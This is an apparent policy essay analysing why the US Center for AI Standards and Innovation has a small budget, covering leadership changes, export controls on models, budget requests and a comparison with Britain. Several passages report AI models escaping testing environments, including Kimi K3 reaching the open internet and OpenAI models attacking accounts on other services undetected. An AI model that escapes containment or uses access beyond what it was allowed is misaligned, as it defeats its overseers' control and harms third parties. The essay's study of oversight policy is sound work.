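In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department said it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. If the Post was right, the dismissal is stronger evidence of a feud with one company than of the administration's views on testing AI.

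The Commerce Department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and did not explain why.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave much of the responsibility for testing to other agencies. The Treasury, NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The three agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department,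 through the director of NIST.

The order's test for a covered model is based entirely on cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but often deceived its operators wouldn't qualify.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the Journal's account. CAISI was to continue testing models internally. Some people in the administration felt the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group.

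Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026). He told Cairncross and Michael Kratsios that he supported the administration's work on cybersecurity, but asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help companies and independent testers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

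The halt was not complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, is a 21-page public report on a Chinese model that also includes results for American models. On a test of how far a model can get in exploiting real flaws in the software behind Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The report also covers software engineering, resistance to hijacking, and refusals of dangerous requests, but it does not test whether a model would evade its operators.

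In July, the center and its British counterpart also published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. Khanna (2026), in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, complained more narrowly that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In late 2024, under Biden, the center published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but reports mainly about American models have since become rare.

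Fall resigned in July after three months. By October, the White House was planning to move three of the center's officials closer to its own staff. Officials confirmed some details of these events, and anonymous sources supplied others.

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burns's dismissal | A Commerce spokesman announced Fall's selection | The White House forced Burns out because of his past at Anthropic |
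| Halt to publishing | Budd and Khanna wrote public letters about it, citing press reports; CAISI published on two Chinese models in July | Cairncross and others ordered the halt |
| Fall's departure | A Commerce spokesperson confirmed it and named an acting director | The White House pushed Fall out |
| Reporting to the White House | The White House did not answer questions about it | Two former officials and officials still in government described the arrangement |

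The confirmed facts show that CAISI lost leaders and influence, but not why. Even the account of Fall's departure is inconsistent, since Khanna wrote in one paragraph that Fall had resigned and in another that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted him. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks, but CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

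The reported move to the White House could also help or hurt the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters. Some critics worry that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

Officials who wanted less scrutiny of AI in general probably wouldn't give the work to the NSA, which has far more staff and money than CAISI. The order seems instead to move the work from a small civilian office that could publish its results to intelligence and security agencies that mostly can't. That may be sensible, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help attackers. But voters and most members of Congress will see less evidence of any problems the testers find. Whatever the motive, this could keep those problems off the political agenda,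 an effect that Bachrach and Baratz described.

### Licenses for chips and models

The administration wants the government to keep a strong role in some parts of AI, including chip exports. American companies need a license from the Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to many countries. The department says it has let G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The president also asked Congress to nearly double the budget of the bureau that issues these licenses.

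On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went further and applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a letter to Lutnick, describes this as a license requirement on distributing the models to the public. Anthropic took them offline. Sy and Hudgins called the government's action unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

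Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order had stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing of new models. The Commerce Department relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the two actions don't contradict each other legally, but they are hard to reconcile as policy. The administration later also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer, and CAISI played only a minor part in either decision. Its staff appear to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company withdrew it, but the results seem to have made little difference.

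These interventions are good evidence against a simple version of the deregulation reading, that officials want to leave AI companies alone, but they don't show that officials fear loss of control. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. That concern is about who uses a model rather than what the model might do on its own.

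The administration opposes general rules for American developers but is willing to intervene in particular cases, especially where China is involved. This preference could keep CAISI small even if officials are not hostile to it, because officials who decide case by case, through the president's advisers, have little use for a public testing center with published standards.

### What the 2027 request would buy

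The president's request to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million is the best evidence that the White House isn't trying to underfund the center. But in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST says the $16 million increase is meant to speed up American innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad, and to promote the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

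Under the submission, about $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST names cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and Chinese models as threats, but doesn't mention loss of control.

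The $11 million clearly counts as safety spending if safety means any testing for serious harm, and much of the $5 million might too, but the request commits no money to preventing loss of control. The 34 new positions include five scientists to evaluate AI models and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, at planned salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000. The evaluators could study whether agents evade their restrictions, but their managers could just as easily give them other work.

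Tests done for other purposes can still reveal control problems. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 to find out how dangerous it was as a hacking tool. According to Khanna, the model escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. A laboratory that tests Chinese models for commercial or military reasons will probably come across such behavior too.

NIST's wording is also weak evidence of what its staff believe. Anyone who wanted the White House to approve money for safety research in 2026 had a good reason to describe it as a way to beat China. But officials may really have valued the center only because it helped American companies.

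With the increase requested in the submission, CAISI would publish eight public reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 and 12 a year by 2029, instead of four and five. The White House asked for that money in the spring, but two months later, in June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing. A single plan to keep the public uninformed would not have included that request. More likely, different officials wanted different things, or Mythos changed their minds about what was safe to publish.

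The same budget proposed cutting CISA by about $707 million, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*. CISA is one of the three agencies that Trump later put in charge of the classified tests. In the budget document, the administration accused CISA of caring more about censorship than about protecting critical systems, and Trump had long resented its work on election security. The proposed cut does not show that the White House doubts that cyberattacks happen.

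### Deregulating to win a race

An official can believe in loss of control and still oppose safety rules because they fear that China will take the lead. An official who also thinks that Chinese developers would be less careful might even believe that rules for American companies could make loss of control more likely.

Suppose that, without rules, China has a 20% chance of building the most powerful systems first, and that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 5% if America leads and 15% if China does. The total risk is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%. Suppose also that rules would reduce the risk if America leads to 4% but slow American companies down.

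| Policy | Chance that China leads | Total risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 20% | 7.0% |
| Rules that slow American companies slightly | 21% | 6.3% |
| Rules that slow American companies a lot | 30% | 7.3% |

With these invented numbers, rules reduce the total risk as long as they raise China's chance of leading by less than about seven percentage points. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about rules if they differ on how much rules would slow American companies. If the low cost estimates in Astral Codex Ten's essay are right, recent safety bills would raise China's chance of leading by much less than seven points.

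The calculation also assumes that racing does not add to the risk. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can gain speed by giving up some safety. Teams in the model take more risks when winning matters more to them than avoiding a disaster, and knowing how close their rivals are can make them take even more. If American deregulation pushes Chinese developers to cut corners, the 15% in the example would rise. An official who feared loss of control would then have a reason to seek an agreement with China, and the administration has also begun to discuss one.

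The race argument explains opposition to rules much better than it explains a small budget for CAISI, whose tests are voluntary.

### Whether early rules do harm

Supporters of deregulation have a respectable case that doesn't depend on China. Legislators who regulate a new technology early have to guess where the danger will come from. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, because training computation was then a fair guide to what a model could do. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them reason longer after training, and the threshold doesn't count that computation.

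Rules can also keep new products from appearing, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees the missing products. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making the average new drug noticeably better. Other researchers attributed part of the decline to other causes, such as a shortage of promising compounds. Rules can also favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't. Vice President Vance made this point in Paris about established companies that ask for regulation.

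Critics answer that waiting also has risks. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but its effects are hard to predict then, and by the time people understand them it has become expensive to change. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that nothing may happen until "some scary thing happens", and that there might then be a lot of interest in suddenly strengthening CAISI. Concern about badly designed rules should therefore extend to those Congress would write in the weeks after a disaster.

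The absence of rules hasn't given companies much certainty either, as Anthropic found in June. In August, senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to a model. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by giving companies more reason to build trusted American models, while still letting the government act quickly against real dangers.

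Anyone who wants better evidence before regulating needs testers who can produce it. Britain's institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI.

Opponents of regulation have a reason to fear a bigger CAISI, because some legislators want to turn it into something close to a regulator. The draft Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST and have it license the independent auditors that frontier developers would have to use. A center with hundreds of testers could take on these powers much more easily than one with a few dozen. This is the strongest link between a wish to deregulate and a small budget. Yet the officials with the most to fear from a future regulator work in the White House, which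 asked for the larger budget, and nobody has shown that the appropriators who kept the budget at $10 million had this worry in mind.

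## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Finding out what the appropriators had in mind requires evidence that would look different depending on which reading is right. CAISI's $10 million isn't such evidence, because all four readings are attempts to explain it.

### What each reading predicts

| Observation | Doubt | Developer-pays | Inertia | Deregulation | Do the readings differ? |
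| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President's request against the enacted sum | Low request, similar sum enacted | Low request, or a higher one that fees would cover | Enacted sum near last year's, even if the request is much higher | Low request, or a cut | Yes |
| CAISI's budget after a change of president | Moves if the new president sees the danger differently | Little change | Little change | Falls under a president who wants less regulation | In principle, but **not in 2025**, when a stopgap froze most budgets |
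| CAISI's budget in the months after an incident that kills nobody | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | **No, so it settles nothing** |
| Support for fees or liability | Weak | Strong | No prediction | Opposition | Yes, mainly for developer-pays |
| Growth of similar programs in the same bill | Others grow, CAISI doesn't | Others grow, CAISI doesn't | Other small programs stay flat too | Programs that promote AI grow, overseers don't | Yes, mainly for inertia |
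| Internal budget documents | Officials call the risk remote | Officials say companies should pay | Officials repeat last year's figure without discussion | Officials warn about a more powerful center | Yes, for all four |

After a minor AI incident, all the explanations predict little new money for some months, because agencies have already submitted their requests and Congress rarely treats an event without deaths as an emergency. An AI-caused disaster on the scale of September 11 would be more informative. Congress approved $40 billion within days of those attacks, so if it gave CAISI nothing after a comparable AI disaster, inertia would be a poor explanation.

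The change from Biden to Trump is a poor test of these explanations, even though Trump was much more hostile to AI regulation. The stopgap funding for 2025 would have kept CAISI at $10 million whichever explanation was right, and in 2026 Congress largely ignored the funding the president proposed for NIST.

The remaining public evidence is mixed. A funding request far above the amount enacted supports the inertia explanation, but the same bill expanded the export-control bureau, which counts against it. The sponsors of liability bills also want a larger CAISI, which counts against the developer-pays explanation.

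Internal documents would be the most useful because budget officials have to give each other reasons. Public justifications are a poor substitute because they can omit risks that the people making them take seriously. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than 20 other organizations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI. They mentioned safeguarding the public from harm, but argued mostly from American competitiveness and never mentioned loss of control. Yet one of the signers was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization published a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

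### A worked update

We can use Bayes' rule to turn predictions like these into changes in confidence. The updated probability of each reading is its starting probability times the probability of the observation if that reading is true, divided by the sum of those products for all the readings.

The observation here is the president's 2027 request to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. The four readings start level. **All the probabilities in this example are invented.**

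| Reading | Starting probability | Chance of producing the request | Product | Updated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Developer-pays | 25% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Inertia | 25% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Deregulation | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% | 100% |

A White House request to more than double the center's budget is most likely if inertia explains the low spending, because then the White House may well want a larger center and Congress is the obstacle. A White House that doubted the risk or disliked oversight would seldom make that request. One that wanted companies to pay might make it, because it might still want some public testing.

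The request was deliberate. The money for CAISI is the only program increase in NIST's submission, and most of the agency's other programs would shrink. Kratsios told Congress in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac reported.

But the result depends heavily on the invented numbers. Officials who doubt the risk, or want little regulation, might still pay to test Chinese models and hacking skills, which is much of what the request describes. If the chance of such a request is 30% under the doubt explanation and 20% under the deregulation explanation, the probability of inertia rises only to 36%, and the probability of doubt rises slightly, to 27%.

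The comparison also depends on whose doubt is meant. The president's request is evidence about the White House, but the $10 million figure does not come from the White House. If the doubters are appropriators, the request is no evidence against their doubt, and the doubt reading should get the same 40% as inertia. With the other two numbers in the table unchanged, doubt and inertia then tie at 36%.

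### Why the answer is probably a mixture

The calculation above assumes that exactly one explanation is true. But several can be true at once, and then evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another.

Suppose that doubt and inertia each have a 50% chance of being present, independently of each other, and that either is enough to keep the budget small. Before we see the budget, both, only doubt, only inertia, and neither are equally likely. A small budget rules out only the last possibility. Doubt is present in two of the remaining three, so its probability rises to 67%. If someone then proves that inertia was present, the probability of doubt falls back to 50%. It would be a serious mistake to treat the two explanations as mutually exclusive, because the probability of doubt would then fall to zero.

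If there is more than one cause, we also need to know how much of the shortfall each explains. Suppose the shortfall is the $90 million between CAISI's current budget and Representative Obernolte's estimate of $100 million. If the president asked for only $27 million because the White House was cautious, whatever the motive, and Congress enacts $10 million because of inertia, then CAISI's budget depends on both caution and inertia.

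| | Congress repeats last year's sum | Congress enacts the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House asks for $27 million | $10 million | $27 million |
| White House asks for $100 million | $10 million | $100 million |

Removing inertia first adds $17 million, and then removing the White House's caution adds another $73 million. In the opposite order, removing the caution adds nothing, and removing inertia then adds the full $90 million. So inertia explains either $17 million or $90 million, depending on the order, and there is no good reason to prefer either order. One solution is to average the two results, which assigns $53.5 million to inertia and $36.5 million to caution. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

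Even this simple example has two important causes, and the White House's caution could itself combine doubt, a wish for companies to pay and a dislike of regulation.

### OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, and officials' response is the closest thing so far to a test of how they react to loss of control. In a letter ten days later, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that the company's models had escaped a testing environment and also attacked accounts on other services. They were concerned that OpenAI seemed not to have detected and stopped this as it happened. If they were right, the incident was closer to loss of control in the strict sense than one that staff notice and stop immediately.

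Officials responded within days. Kratsios was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), and the next day he told Congress that CAISI could use more resources. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Officials could then order companies to shut down dangerous models.

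A bipartisan group of six House members proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a post to oversee AI security. Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed that companies submit such models to the NSA for pre-release testing. He said the incident was exactly why the country needed this.

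These proposals would give the government new powers, and Reuters mentions no funding for any of them. Lieu and Moran took loss of control seriously enough to write it into a bill, so it would have been wrong to judge their beliefs by how much money they asked for that week. Their proposal would eventually need money, because the government has to recognize a dangerous model before ordering a company to shut it down.

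Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also asked OpenAI for its logs of the incidents. OpenAI replied on August 31 by pointing to its own reports and to assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Casar called the response insufficient because it did not include the logs. In the autumn, the White House added the voluntary pact with developers and the demand that they report incidents, and three agencies published their advice on control incidents.

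CAISI had received no new money as a result of this by early December. Its budget was still $10 million a year in November, according to ABC News, and the stopgap funding that runs until December 11 keeps NIST at roughly last year's rate. The two proposals for an increase came before the disclosure, so neither was a reaction to it. The White House sent its request in April, and the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill in June, after expanding the center's tasks to include research on explaining how models work.

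Senate appropriators published their drafts on November 12, almost four months after the disclosure. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that they proposed modest increases for NSF and for science at NASA, where the House wanted cuts of 20% and 17%. But the bill that covers NIST was still dated June in its heading, so appropriators may have settled many of the figures before OpenAI's disclosure. The government may also have spent more in ways the public can't see. The NSA's budget is secret, and agencies can move existing staff to a new problem without asking Congress for money.

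The lack of new money is weak evidence for any of the explanations, because the incident killed nobody, it came too late for the regular 2027 requests, and Congress spent much of the autumn on an election and unrelated budget disputes. The lack of money does show that lawmakers didn't regard the incident as an emergency on the scale of September 11 or Covid-19. But someone can believe that AI systems will escape control and still think this case called for better security at OpenAI.

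The president's request for fiscal 2028, due early in 2027, will be a better test. If the White House asks for $27 million again, slow budgeting in Congress can't be the reason for the low figure. A request near $100 million would suggest that the incident changed some minds, particularly if the money was for research on control.

### Britain's larger budget

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, although the American economy is almost eight times as large as Britain's. Britain therefore spends about 60 times as much relative to the size of its economy. If budgets were a reliable measure of belief in loss-of-control risk, British ministers would have to be far more worried about it than American officials.

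In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and that November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave three reasons for funding the institute publicly. Developers might do their own safety research, but they had no common standard of quality. Only governments could test for some national security risks, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. Governments also needed to understand the technology before they could make good policy.

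This is mostly an argument about who should do the testing, and the developer-pays explanation assumes the opposite. Two governments that agreed about the danger could therefore have very different budgets. Britain also has less power to make developers pay, since most of the leading ones are American. Funding its own testers gives it some influence over companies it can't easily tax or regulate.

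British ministers have not described the institute mainly as a defense against loss of control. In February 2025, days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and serious risks to national security, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). Four months later, Secretary Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the American center. The two governments made similar name changes while spending very different amounts.

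In March 2025, the UK government launched a £5 million research fund under the institute. The government said that the risks grew as AI became more capable, and that the research would increase public confidence, leading to more adoption of AI and faster growth. NIST also links CAISI's work to the adoption of AI. A government can evidently justify a safety institute by its economic benefits and still fund a large one.

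The contrast is even sharper when safety funding is compared with spending on building and adopting AI. Britain's 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, provided £2 billion for the government's plan to expand the use of AI. Of that, £240 million, or 12%, was for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Four years of CAISI's current budget would be less than 1% of the $5 billion pledged for the Genesis Mission, although the comparison is rough because the British plan and Genesis differ in scope.

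However, the sums depend on the budget system as well as on what officials want. In Britain, the Treasury and the departments agree on spending for several years at a time, and Parliament hardly ever changes those plans. The House of Commons can't raise a department's budget on its own, and it last refused one of the government's spending estimates in 1919. A minister who persuades the Treasury therefore usually gets the money, while an American official who persuades the White House still has to persuade two congressional subcommittees, and then do it again the next year.

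Comparing the British budget with the president's request is therefore fairer, since each is roughly what the executive wanted. Britain's £60 million a year is about $80 million, three times the $27 million the White House requested. A threefold difference could still reflect different beliefs, but much of the original eightfold difference exists because Congress hasn't enacted the request.

Inferring beliefs from a budget can also be misleading in Britain's case. The British science department (DSIT 2025) lists £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. A footnote explains that the money is meant to maintain current operations, so the 9% drop and the level funding until 2030 need not reflect how worried ministers expect to be. DSIT also describes its figures as a guide, because it can move money between programs and years.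 Britain could therefore respond to an incident without waiting for the next spending review.

CAISI may benefit from British spending. It tests some models together with its British counterpart, and American officials who see the British results have less reason to pay for the same tests.

Comparing the United States with several countries would be more informative than comparing it with Britain alone. In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy found that the United States had announced less money for its AI safety institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had for theirs. But the figures covered different periods, and the group had to guess that the European money would last five years. A more careful study would compare what each executive branch requested, what each legislature approved and how much of the approved money paid for work on loss of control.

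### Evidence that people could still obtain

The final 2027 appropriation will probably be the first evidence available. If Congress passes another stopgap for the whole year, CAISI's budget will show almost nothing about what appropriators think. If appropriators negotiate a full bill and still choose $10 million, inattention will be a less convincing explanation than it was in 2026, because the president, the science committee and many advocacy groups have now asked for more. Funding of $27 million would suggest that the White House's caution is now the main limit, and a higher sum would suggest that some appropriators are more concerned than the White House.

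An increase for CAISI would be stronger evidence of priority if NIST's budget were shrinking than if it were growing. House appropriators would cut the agency's laboratory funding by 14% from its 2026 level. The wording could also be evidence, because if negotiators changed CAISI's ceiling to a minimum, they would prevent the administration from spending less than that amount.

The most useful documents would be the proposals and replies that pass between NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office, which exist but aren't public. These exchanges were complete for the 2027 request by June 2026, according to Gates and Szakal. A record should therefore exist of what NIST wanted for CAISI before anyone else changed it. If NIST asked for $80 million and the budget office allowed $27 million, the office's reasons would be much better evidence than the public request. If NIST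 asked for only $27 million, critics would have to explain why the center's own agency didn't ask for more.

Agencies normally keep these exchanges confidential, and the Freedom of Information Act lets them withhold internal deliberations for 25 years. Some have come out sooner, including the budget office's draft decisions for NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, which reporters obtained in April 2025.

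Congress could also require CAISI to publish its own estimate of how much it could usefully spend. The National Cancer Institute has had the right since 1971 to send the president a budget that its parent agencies can't change, and the military services give Congress lists of priorities that the president's request leaves out. Obernolte's bill could include a similar rule for CAISI. An estimate like this would also have helped him choose a figure for the amendment he withdrew.

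NIST's spending records are already public. According to its submission, NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million Congress provided for all its AI work in fiscal 2025, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 positions. It planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, including money carried over. These figures don't show how much of the unspent money was CAISI's, and stopgap funding and the change of administration may have delayed hiring and contracts. But with a quarter of the money left, an appropriator could reasonably have asked whether NIST was ready for more. Separate figures for CAISI would show whether money or hiring limited it more.

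Researchers could also survey appropriators anonymously. A budget reflects at most the product of two beliefs, so the survey should ask separately how likely officials think a catastrophic loss of control is and how much of that risk they think an extra $90 million would remove. Researchers could then test the other readings by varying the proposal. Some respondents would see a taxpayer-funded expansion of CAISI, and others would see the same expansion funded by a fee on developers. Much higher support for the fee version would favor the developer-pays reading. Another version could give CAISI the power to license auditors, and a sharp fall in support would favor the deregulation reading.

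The sample would be small, because only about 30 lawmakers sit on the two subcommittees that set CAISI's budget. Suppose all of them answered, and nine of the 15 who saw the fee version supported the expansion, compared with five of the 15 who saw the taxpayer version. Even if the fee made no difference to anyone, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the fee's favor about one time in seven. Researchers could collect more data from the same lawmakers by asking each about several versions. They could also include the committee staff, who draft many of the figures that members later approve.
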